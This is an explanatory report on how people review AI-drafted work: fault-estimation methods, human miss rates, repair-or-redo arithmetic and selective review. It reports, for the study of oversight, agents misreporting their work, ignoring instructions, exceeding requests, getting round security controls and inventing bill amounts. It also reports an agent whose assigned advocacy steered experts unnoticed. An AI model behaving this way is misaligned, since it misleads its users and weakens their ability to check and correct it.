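El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the size of this bias by simulating inspections of a document with 30 defects. In one case, two capable inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding any given defect, and Chapman's estimate was typically exact. When ten of the defects instead had only an 8% chance of detection, the typical estimate fell 27% short. The two inspectors would find about 20 defects between them and estimate a total of 22, so they would believe two were left when there were ten.

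Tests on real documents also gave low estimates. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, used requirements documents with known defects that software professionals at NASA had reviewed. They concluded that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best versions were typically off by 5–16%.

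El-Emam and Laitenberger are more positive about using two inspectors because they focus on whether a manager should order another inspection, a decision that may not require knowing the number of remaining defects. In their simulations, Chapman's estimate of that number generally led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting twice, even when the estimate was wrong.

Other errors push the estimate up. If one reviewer reports things that aren't faults, her list gets longer but the overlap doesn't grow. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the exact size of this effect when the other list is complete and correct. In that case, the estimate doubles if only half the entries on her list are real faults. The estimate will also be too high if two reviewers divide the work, with one taking the figures and the other the prose, because their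 lists will overlap too little.

An experiment with AI reviewers allows the formula to be checked directly on AI-written work. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help*, used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean, with five planted errors in each. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, and 35 of these were found by both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 102 errors. The two reviewers found 85 different errors, so about 17 should have remained, but 65 did, almost four times as many.

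This is a single run, and Song didn't check by hand whether the program matched findings to planted errors correctly. But the direction is what the theory predicts, and the results show why. When GPT-5.4 also had the original request, it caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions. The two reviewers agreed about the easy errors, and from that agreement the formula calculated that they had found most of the errors.

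Two sessions of the same model would probably be worse, because their findings overlapped more than those of different models. Only about three in ten of the findings from Song's reviewers matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects. The calculation above leaves out the findings that didn't match, but a firm wouldn't know which ones to leave out, so it would need a person to confirm each finding before using the formula.

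Adding reviewers helps only with faults that at least one of them can see. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Two reviewers of a brief that leaves out a pending lawsuit could therefore return long, closely matching lists of faults without either mentioning the lawsuit.

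An older alternative is to plant faults and see how many the reviewer finds. If she finds 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real ones in total. Briand and colleagues trace this idea to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM, and they cite the standard objection that planted faults are easier to find than real ones. That would again make the estimate too low.

Most of these biases hide faults, so the firm can trust a small overlap between two reviewers' lists more than a large one. If two careful reviewers confirm their findings and still have few in common, the firm has good reason to order another review. If their lists are nearly the same, they may have found everything, or they may both be missing the same kind of fault. A third reviewer who checks only what the brief should contain, without reading the other two lists, is more likely to show the firm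 which is true.

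## How well do people catch a model's faults?

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that a diligent analyst finds nine out of ten faults in a full review. Human reviewers often do much worse, and firms rely on them heavily. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 agent systems in use, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate the work.

One direct measurement comes from *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI that rates teaching videos. Researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts how much they agreed with each rating. The experts detected 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points, 41% of those wrong by three and 55% of those wrong by four, the largest errors.

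Reviewers may also not realise how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that gave no outward sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular defect. Rereading the financial brief for sense would be a generic check.

### Faster, more persuasive and more often wrong

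*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in *Organization Science*, reports the best-known experiment on this problem. Dell'Acqua, who ran the earlier study of recruiters, conducted it with colleagues and Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023, a model now of historical interest only. Of the 758 consultants who took part, 373 worked on a case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would fail at it.

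The consultants had to advise a fictional chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. If a consultant simply pasted in the instructions and the files, GPT-4 gave the wrong recommendation.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence rating out of 10 |
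|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 min | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 min | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and a short training in prompting | 60% | 26 min | 7.3 |

Taken together, the two groups with GPT-4 answered correctly about 19 percentage points less often than the group without it. The trained group did worst, although the difference between it and the untrained group could be due to chance.

The coherence ratings came from graders who didn't know the correct answer and judged only how clear and persuasive the reasoning was. Among the consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points higher than those without. A manager who read only the final recommendation would have had less reason to doubt a wrong answer if the consultant had used GPT-4.

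This was a single case, chosen because the model would fail on it, so the 19 points don't measure how often AI harms consulting work. On the 18 tasks that suited GPT-4, the other consultants worked about 25% faster with it and produced better answers. A current model might well solve the brand case, but people still face the same difficulty whenever a task that looks ordinary is one their model gets wrong. The consultants had this difficulty even though they had a bonus at stake and didn't have to use the model's answer.

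A newer and much smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), found a similar trade-off with agents. Twenty professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. The experts more often split the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

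### Anthropic's trial of deference

Delegated work also involves choices that have no single right answer. For example, the analyst's brief could report each company's total debt or its debt minus its cash. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial which suggests that experts who work with an agent often don't make these choices themselves, although it is commonly assumed that they do.

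In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to expand or end it.

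The analysis included four decisions with two defensible options each, such as how to measure productivity and which statistical method to use. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent was instructed to make the best honest case for that option, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option. The participants didn't know about the coin flips or the instructions.

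In Cornelißen (2026), *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. If the coin flip had assigned the agent the other option, about 72% of the choices would have changed (86% minus 14%). When the agent argued against a side participants had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them.

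A separate coin flip set which final recommendation the agent would favour. This had a weaker effect, raising the share of participants who made that recommendation by 17 percentage points. The result wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069), and with only 50 recommendations, the true effect could plausibly be zero or twice as large. However, the agent may also have influenced the recommendation through the earlier steps. In an exploratory analysis, the assigned sides on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

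Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give it as the reason, so this doesn't prove that they were fooling themselves. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

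Similar denials occur without AI. The Transmitter describes a study in which estate agents and students saw listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed the agents' valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, but most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgment.

The trial had several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 people had started. Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent was also instructed to take a side. But when the researchers ran it without those instructions, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs, so an ordinary agent also favors certain options and would nudge many teams the same way.

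The 86% doesn't measure missed faults, because both options were defensible and a participant who accepted the agent's choice had no fault to catch. Deferring may have been a sensible way to save time. The agent may also have improved the work overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. If the two groups were comparable, using AI made the participants' analyses much sounder but somewhat less independent.

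The trial matters more for whether an approval reflects the reviewer's own judgment. A firm that asks a senior analyst to approve a recommendation because it wants her independent judgment may instead get the model's preference in her words. A reviewer who looks only for errors won't notice, because neither the option the model prefers nor the alternative is an error.

### Why people miss rare faults

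People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that established it, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for targets in images. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

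Researchers have since found the low-prevalence effect in many other search tasks, including reading mammograms and looking for skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people susceptible to it.

People miss rare targets partly because they give up sooner. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation…*, note that when targets are rare, people are quicker to answer that there isn't one. People may also want stronger evidence before they answer that there is. Mind wandering is another likely cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of images and attribute most of the misses to it.

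Some of the laboratory effect comes from people pressing the wrong button rather than failing to see the target. People who have answered "absent" dozens of times in a row can press that button before they stop themselves. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* says this bias explains the effect in some circumstances. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let participants correct their last answer, the participants caught many of these mistakes, so Fleck and Mitroff doubted that rarity was a general cause of high miss rates. Later studies still found the effect hard to remove, but the jump from 7% to 30% probably overstates it for a reviewer who can go back and change an answer.

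If reviewers of briefs missed faults at the rates Wolfe found, fewer faults would still get past them as the language model improved. Suppose the share of briefs with a fault fell from 50% to 1%. Out of 1,000 briefs, the reviewer would miss 35 of 500 faults before the improvement and 3 of 10 after it. Escaped faults would fall by a factor of about 12, while the error rate fell by a factor of 50. Lijo's model also predicts that a better language model brings a smaller gain than its accuracy suggests, but his analyst chooses to check less. In the visual-search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets even though nobody has told them to lower their standards.

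A firm that measures its reviewers' catch rate should use a realistic share of faulty drafts. If half the drafts in the test contain a fault, the reviewers will probably catch a larger share of faults than they do in ordinary work.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to documents. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, unlike a brief signal on a monitor, stays in view until the expert decides to move on, and the same is true of a page. But a weapon is visible in the X-ray itself, while an analyst can detect the stale debt figure only by checking it against the filing. If she compares all twelve figures with their sources, she doesn't have to decide when to stop searching. The effect should be stronger when she reads through a brief and asks herself whether anything looks wrong. This is an inference from how the tasks differ, as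 there seems to be no experiment that varied how often AI drafts contain faults and measured how many of those faults human reviewers caught.

*Errors in visual search* found that people searching images missed clearly visible targets almost entirely at random, but tended to miss the same hard-to-see targets each time. By analogy, someone who rereads a brief may catch a misspelt company name they overlooked the first time, but would probably miss an out-of-date debt figure again.

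### How users meet and handle agents' failures

Outside the laboratory, people often learn about an agent's failures only by chance or much later. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a model to find those that described a failure. They then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Two of the researchers also worked on DELEGATE-52.

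The researchers counted only failures in how an agent carried out its work, such as exceeding its instructions or claiming to have done something it hadn't, and left out cases where it couldn't solve a problem. The 4,367 posts that qualified described 6,623 failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. The most common was continuing to run without making progress (15.4%), followed by ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%), departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5%) and misreporting what it had done (10.3%). One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

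In the survey, each person read short scenarios for five of the categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Across the 23 categories, people tended to rate the more serious failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). For example, they rated getting round a security control among the most serious and hardest to notice, and asking for permission too often among the least serious.

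These ratings are opinions and don't measure how well people detect failures. People may rate a failure as more serious because they doubt they would notice it. Users can also report only the failures they know about. More people said they had experienced the types of failure they thought were easy to notice, so hidden failures may be more common than the survey suggests.

People also had trouble recalling failures. When asked to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific case that counted as a failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. After reading the scenarios, people reported having experienced all 23 between them. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it. A manager who asks staff what goes wrong with their agents should therefore give them examples.

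People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did people who only thought it plausible, and they were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned how to deal with it or got used to it. One participant found that an agent had changed more than requested, threw away all the changes and redid the repair by hand. The participant still rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again, but now reads the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

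The most common long-term response was to change the instructions, which made up 36% of the proposed measures. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and to check by hand after it had misreported its work. Mittal and colleagues didn't test whether any of these measures worked. Their participants were heavy users, and nearly half worked in software engineering.

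### Do the remedies work?

Results from Anthropic's trial, by Herdağdelen and colleagues, suggest that a reviewer who forms her own view first is only partly protected from a model's influence. Participants who already had a view gave it up in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. The researchers suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or argue for both options, but they didn't test either.

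The experts in *EduPanel* stuck to their own views more. Where the AI's rating contained a planted error, they revised 21% of their own ratings, but only 17% of those revisions were misdirected, so the errors misled them in about 4% of these cases. The study had no comparison group that saw the AI's rating first, so it can't show that making their own ratings first protected the experts.

Asking people to stop and reconsider, a technique called cognitive forcing, has a mixed record. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a trial in which it failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. But *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) found that prompts built into an AI tool reduced people's reliance on its wrong suggestions. To form a view in advance on a brief full of figures, a reviewer would have to look up each figure before reading the draft. This would catch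 the stale debt figure, but it takes almost as long as doing that part of the work by hand.

Planting test faults addresses a different problem, the rarity of real faults. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues later tried for reducing the low-prevalence effect. Making people answer more slowly, having two people search together and adding common targets alongside the rare ones all failed to help. The only method that helped was showing people an occasional burst of images with many targets, during which they learned whether each answer was right. They then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

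In cancer screening, a false alarm can send a healthy woman for further tests. In a financial brief, it usually means spending two minutes looking up a figure that turns out to be correct, while a missed fault might take ten hours to sort out. So a remedy that radiologists reject for its false alarms could still suit document review, if it works on documents.

Planting enough faults to make them common is a lot of work when the model makes few of its own. If 10 of 1,000 briefs contain a real fault, the firm has to plant faults in another 90 to reach 10%. It then has to remove every planted fault before the briefs go out, including those the analyst missed. Short practice sessions on old briefs would avoid the risk of sending out a planted fault and are closer to the bursts that worked. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people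 screen each image.

Incentives may help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal, but how common a target was still mattered more. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from both methods. An employer could hardly use false feedback for long, because it means telling staff untrue things about their own performance.

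A second reviewer adds little if she misses the same faults as the first, which may be more likely when faults are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see the same low share of positive cases can develop the same bias, so their errors overlap. Automatic aids can also make good reviewers worse. The Transmitter reports that when 50 professional mammogram readers used software that marks suspicious areas, the six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers.

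Reducing reviewers' workload seems the safest remedy, and the findings on drifting attention support it indirectly. *Errors in visual search* concludes that misses of clearly visible targets may be hard to reduce without spending more time and attention. More time alone may not be enough, because people didn't find rare targets more often when Wolfe and colleagues forced them to slow down. There seems to be no direct evidence from people reviewing AI drafts.

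How a firm reduces a reviewer's load also matters. Suppose the analyst has two hours for 20 briefs and finds faults at the rate in Lijo's example, where an average fault takes five minutes to find. With six minutes per brief, she finds about 70% of the faults. If she reviews only ten briefs for 12 minutes each and the others go out unread, she finds 91% of the faults in those ten but only 45% of the total. Reviewing only ten would catch more faults overall only if she were far less attentive when reviewing all 20. The firm gets the full benefit of a lighter load only if it delegates fewer briefs or gives her more hours.

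## When does it pay for a person to finish what the model started?

Once the analyst has found faults in a brief, she can repair it or throw it away and write her own. She should keep the draft if the remaining repairs will take less time than writing a new one. The time she has already spent reviewing it shouldn't affect this choice, because she can't get it back.

Suppose a person takes 90 minutes to write a brief by hand. She has reviewed a model's draft for 30 minutes and expects the repairs to take another 70. She should repair it, because starting over would take 20 minutes longer, even though the total of 100 minutes is ten more than if she had never asked for the draft. She should count the review time when deciding whether to ask the model for the next brief. If most drafts turn out like this one, she should write it herself.

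Reviewing a draft can also make it quicker to start again. If those 30 minutes taught her enough about the companies to write her own brief in 60, she should discard the draft.

### What moves the break-even point

Suppose she still needs U minutes to understand the draft well enough to change it safely. Each repair takes r minutes, and doing the task again would take D minutes. She should keep the draft if the number of repairs is below

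(D − U)/r.

If D is 90 minutes and r is 10 minutes, she breaks even at nine repairs when she already understands the draft, at seven when she needs 20 minutes to understand it, and at four when she needs 50. U, the time she needs to understand the draft, is close to zero for a brief with twelve separate figures, but it can be most of the total time for a program or a financial model, where she has to trace how each part depends on the others.

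The formula uses the number of repairs rather than the number of faults, because four wrong figures from the same outdated filing may need only one repair. But a single fault can make a draft worthless. If the model compared the wrong companies, the only repair is to write the brief again.

A draft with several known faults may also contain others that the person reviewing it missed. Suppose repairing the draft would save her 30 minutes over starting again, but leave a one-in-ten chance of a hidden fault that takes ten hours to sort out. That risk adds 60 minutes on average, so she should start again if her own version would be much less likely to contain such a fault.

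### The GDPval calculation

OpenAI has published figures that allow a rough version of this calculation for real professional work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the models' output with an expert's without being told which was which.

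An expert needed 404 minutes for one of the 220 tasks on average, and a grader needed 109 minutes to review the output. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and graders rated 39% of its drafts better than the expert's work. If an expert reviews every draft and uses the 39% as they are, the average time per task is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × (time to fix a draft that didn't win).

| What the expert does with the other 61% | Average time per task | Speed compared with working alone |
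|---|---|---|
| Redoes the whole task | 360 min | 1.12 times |
| Makes repairs that take half the full time | 237 min | 1.7 times |
| Makes repairs that take a quarter of the full time | 175 min | 2.3 times |
| Makes no repairs | 113.5 min | 3.56 times |

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the person redoes the whole task, which gives the first row. Lijo points out that this assumption determines the result, and he treats the first and last rows as the limits of the range consistent with the data.

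If experts fully redo every task where the model's draft doesn't win, asking for a draft saves time only when more than 28% of drafts win (113.5/404). GPT-4o's drafts won 12.5% of the time, so using them would have slowed the experts down. Drafts from o4-mini, an older reasoning model, won 29.1% of the time, so using them would have taken the experts about as long as working without a draft.

Assuming a full redo of every losing draft is probably too pessimistic for GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the losing drafts. These experts called about 29% bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, and thought another 23% were better than the human's work. Most of the rest were usable but weaker. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, at most about 18% of the total, she would work about 2.2 times as fast but would accept some work worse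 than her own.

### Why review time limits the gain

A better model reduces the repairs but not the 109 minutes of review. If the expert still reviewed everything, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make her only 3.7 times as fast (404/109). Lijo notes that OpenAI counted only the model's time when it said, in announcing the benchmark, that models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts.

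Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's limit from 3.56 to about 6.8. The expert can also save time by giving up sooner on drafts she is going to redo. If she recognised each one after 20 minutes instead of 109, GPT-5 would make her 1.3 times as fast, up from 1.12, even if she redid them in full.

The 109 minutes may overstate how long review takes in real work, because the graders were seeing each task for the first time and comparing at least two pieces of work, while a manager who assigned the task would already know the background. But the calculation assumes that review catches every mistake, so it leaves out the harm from serious ones that get through.

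It also leaves out the time to write the instructions. The GDPval prompts explained each task in detail. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Someone who hasn't yet written down what she wants must do so first or accept weaker drafts.

### Experts alone, experts with AI and AI alone

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), a much newer study using the same 220 tasks, measured how long experts took when they used AI. Its main aim was to find how much economic value AI produces per unit of energy, so it compared the output of AI models with work by experts without AI and by other experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 in a chat window.

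The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, weighted by each occupation's economic importance, which makes them about 1.3 times as fast. That time includes writing prompts, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The gain is near the bottom of the range for GPT-5, even though the models were newer.

The experts who used AI also seem to have produced better work than the unassisted experts. GLM 5.2, working alone, matched or beat the unassisted experts on 128 of the 220 tasks (58%), but matched or beat the experts who used AI only about half as often. Different people produced the two sets of work, which may explain some of the difference. An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged the work. It agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons and may have favoured the style of AI-assisted documents.

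GLM 5.2 was well behind the leading models on HANDBOOK.md, so one of those working alone would probably have done better here too.

GLM 5.2 took about 84% less time than the assisted experts on the tasks where it matched them. But a firm can't tell which tasks those are without reviewing the work, which weakens the case for autonomous use. The model was also inconsistent. Zeinali and colleagues ran it four times on each task, and the tasks where at least three attempts matched the assisted expert were worth less than the cost of running the model.

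### When experts are faster by hand

Under the repair-or-redo rule, a draft is less worth repairing when the person could do the task quickly herself. Becker, Rush and colleagues at the AI evaluation organisation METR tested AI tools with people in this position in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and they took 19% longer. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

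The developers slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw out all the changes and solved it by hand. If he kept going because of the time he had already spent, he made the mistake the rule warns against.

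Lijo reanalysed the data and found that the size of the slowdown depends on how it is measured. A typical task took 19% longer with AI, but total working hours rose by 24% because times with AI varied more and some were very long. With a method better suited to a sample of only 16 developers, the uncertainty range for the 19% just includes zero. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so the share of tasks where AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

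The slowdown has probably disappeared with newer tools. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true time savings are probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where a draft saves the most time.

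### Code that works but isn't finished

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* also estimated how long it would take to repair an agent's work. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects in the first trial. Its code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but when the researchers read 15 of its solutions, they found none that a project could accept without changes. Each had at least three of five kinds of problem, which included faulty core functions, missing tests and poor documentation.

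The researchers estimated that an average solution needed 42 minutes of repairs, compared with the 78 minutes the original developers took by hand. The four solutions that passed the tests needed 26 minutes on average, so the 11 that failed needed about 48. On average, then, even a draft that didn't work was worth keeping. Many of the problems were omissions, such as missing documentation, which a person can usually add without untangling the agent's code.

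These averages leave 36 minutes for writing instructions, reviewing the code and understanding it. A developer who needed longer than that would have finished sooner without the draft. The repair times are also rough guesses, which the researchers made by comparing each solution with a finished human version. A reviewer without that version would probably take longer.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) used a larger sample, in which four of the software's maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging means accepting it.) The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. This estimate allows for their inconsistency, since they also rejected 32% of the human-written changes that the projects had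 accepted.

How easily a person can repair a rejected change depends on why it was rejected. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that passed but was badly written. Bad style is often easier to fix than a wrong approach, so drafts may become more worth repairing even when the share of perfect ones hardly rises. But not all the rejected changes were nearly finished. The share of changes that maintainers rated more than 80% finished was also only about half the share that passed the tests.

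### Sending the draft back

A reviewer can explain what is wrong with a draft and ask the model to try again instead of repairing it herself. Yi, Liu and colleagues, who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested this in *UpBench* (2025) on 322 jobs from the site. They chose simple, fixed-price jobs that clients had already paid for. Experienced freelancers wrote the grading criteria, and work passed only if it met every criterion marked critical or important. When a model failed, a freelancer gave it feedback on each criterion and it tried again.

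| Model | Jobs passed at first | Jobs passed after one round of feedback | Retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 passed 40% of jobs on its first attempt but only 23% of the jobs it retried, even with expert feedback, probably because the jobs it had failed were harder than average. This casts doubt on another calculation by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which an expert keeps requesting new drafts until one is good enough and works 1.39 times as fast. The calculation assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success as the first.

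Suppose a reviewer could finish a failed draft herself in an hour, while giving feedback and reviewing a second draft would take 30 minutes. If the second draft has a one-in-five chance of success, sending the work back saves her 12 minutes of repairs on average. That is less than the 30 minutes it takes, so she should finish the draft herself. Feedback would be more worthwhile if even a failed second draft needed fewer repairs. That may often be true, because the average criterion score on the retried jobs rose by roughly 40–70%.

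### Handing over one step or the whole task

A person can also avoid much of the repair by giving the model only the steps it does well. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) recorded 48 freelancers and four AI agents doing the same 16 tasks, ranging from analysing data to designing a logo. The freelancers could use any tools, and about a quarter of them used AI.

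Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it. Those who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the result. This fits the rule well, but the evidence is weak. Only about 12 of the freelancers used AI, and about three of them had it do the whole task. They also chose how to use it, and Wang and colleagues suggest that people with less expertise may have been more likely to hand over the whole task.

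On tasks that both completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time than people. But the agents succeeded much less often, and some of their failed work wasn't worth repairing. When one agent couldn't read scanned bills, it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet. A reviewer would have to notice that the amounts were false and then enter every one again.

In another task, an agent failed because it couldn't navigate the folders to find the data. A person then collected the files, and the agent did the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is only one example, but it shows why having the person go first can help. The person did the step the agent couldn't, so there was no faulty draft to repair.

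### Where assistant use beats autonomous use

Assistant use is better than autonomous use when the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. In the GDPval example, a review takes 109 minutes, so if 18% of GPT-5's drafts are unfit for use, an expert spends about ten hours on review for each unfit draft she finds. Somebody has to redo that draft whether she or the client finds it, so a full review is worthwhile only if an unfit draft would cause more than ten hours of trouble beyond the redo. A wrong valuation in a loan application could easily do that, but a weak summary for colleagues probably wouldn't. For work between these two cases, a shorter check may be best.

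Yi and colleagues use a similar rule. They multiply a job's value by the chance of success, subtract the cost, and choose the method with the highest result. If feedback raises Claude Sonnet 4's success rate by 11.5 percentage points and costs an extra $10 per job, the feedback pays for itself on jobs worth more than about $87. They conclude that AI alone suits the least valuable jobs, AI with human help suits jobs of middling value, and people working alone suit the most valuable jobs.

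This rule is too favourable to autonomous use because it treats a failed job as worth nothing, when a wrong result that somebody relies on can do more damage than the job was worth. If experts do better work in less time with AI, as Zeinali and colleagues found, then working without it is not the better choice at any job value.

But assistant use can be worse than working alone if people don't catch the model's mistakes. In the consulting experiment described earlier, GPT-4 made people faster but more often wrong. Lijo calculates that this was worthwhile only if somebody could catch and fix a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole case took without AI.

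AI help can also be worthwhile even when it saves no time. In a trial that Lijo summarises, physicians who used AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5% higher on their reasoning.

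## Can the model or an automatic check show the reviewer where to look?

In the GDPval calculation, an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft, even when it needs no changes. She could save much of that time if she knew which drafts were likely to contain a fault. The model that wrote the drafts, a second model or an ordinary program can flag them.

### How selective review works

In selective review, a firm gives every output a risk score, checks the riskiest ones and uses the rest without checking them. Suppose a model has written 1,000 financial briefs, 100 of them faulty, and the firm will accept faults in at most 2% of the briefs it doesn't check.

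With an informative score, the riskiest 500 briefs might include 90 of the 100 faulty ones. That leaves ten faulty briefs in the other 500, which is exactly 2%, so the analyst can stop there and review half as many briefs as she would without the score.

With a useless score, the 500 briefs rated riskiest contain about 50 faulty ones, and so do the other 500. However many she checks, about 10% of the rest will be faulty, so she has to check all 1,000.

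Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give the general formula:

faulty share of the unchecked outputs = error rate × (1 − share of faulty outputs selected) / (1 − share of outputs checked).

In the example, this is 10% × 0.1/0.5, or 2%, and it covers only the outputs nobody reads. If the analyst overlooks the fault in three out of ten faulty briefs she checks, another 27 faulty briefs go undetected in the half she reads.

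The AUROC is a common measure of how well a score ranks outputs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen sound output gets a better score than a randomly chosen faulty one. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. Gulati and Wunder prove that, at a given error rate, it depends only on the share of faults caught, averaged over every possible amount of checking from none to all. A firm that can check only one brief in twenty should instead measure the share of faults it catches when it checks that many.

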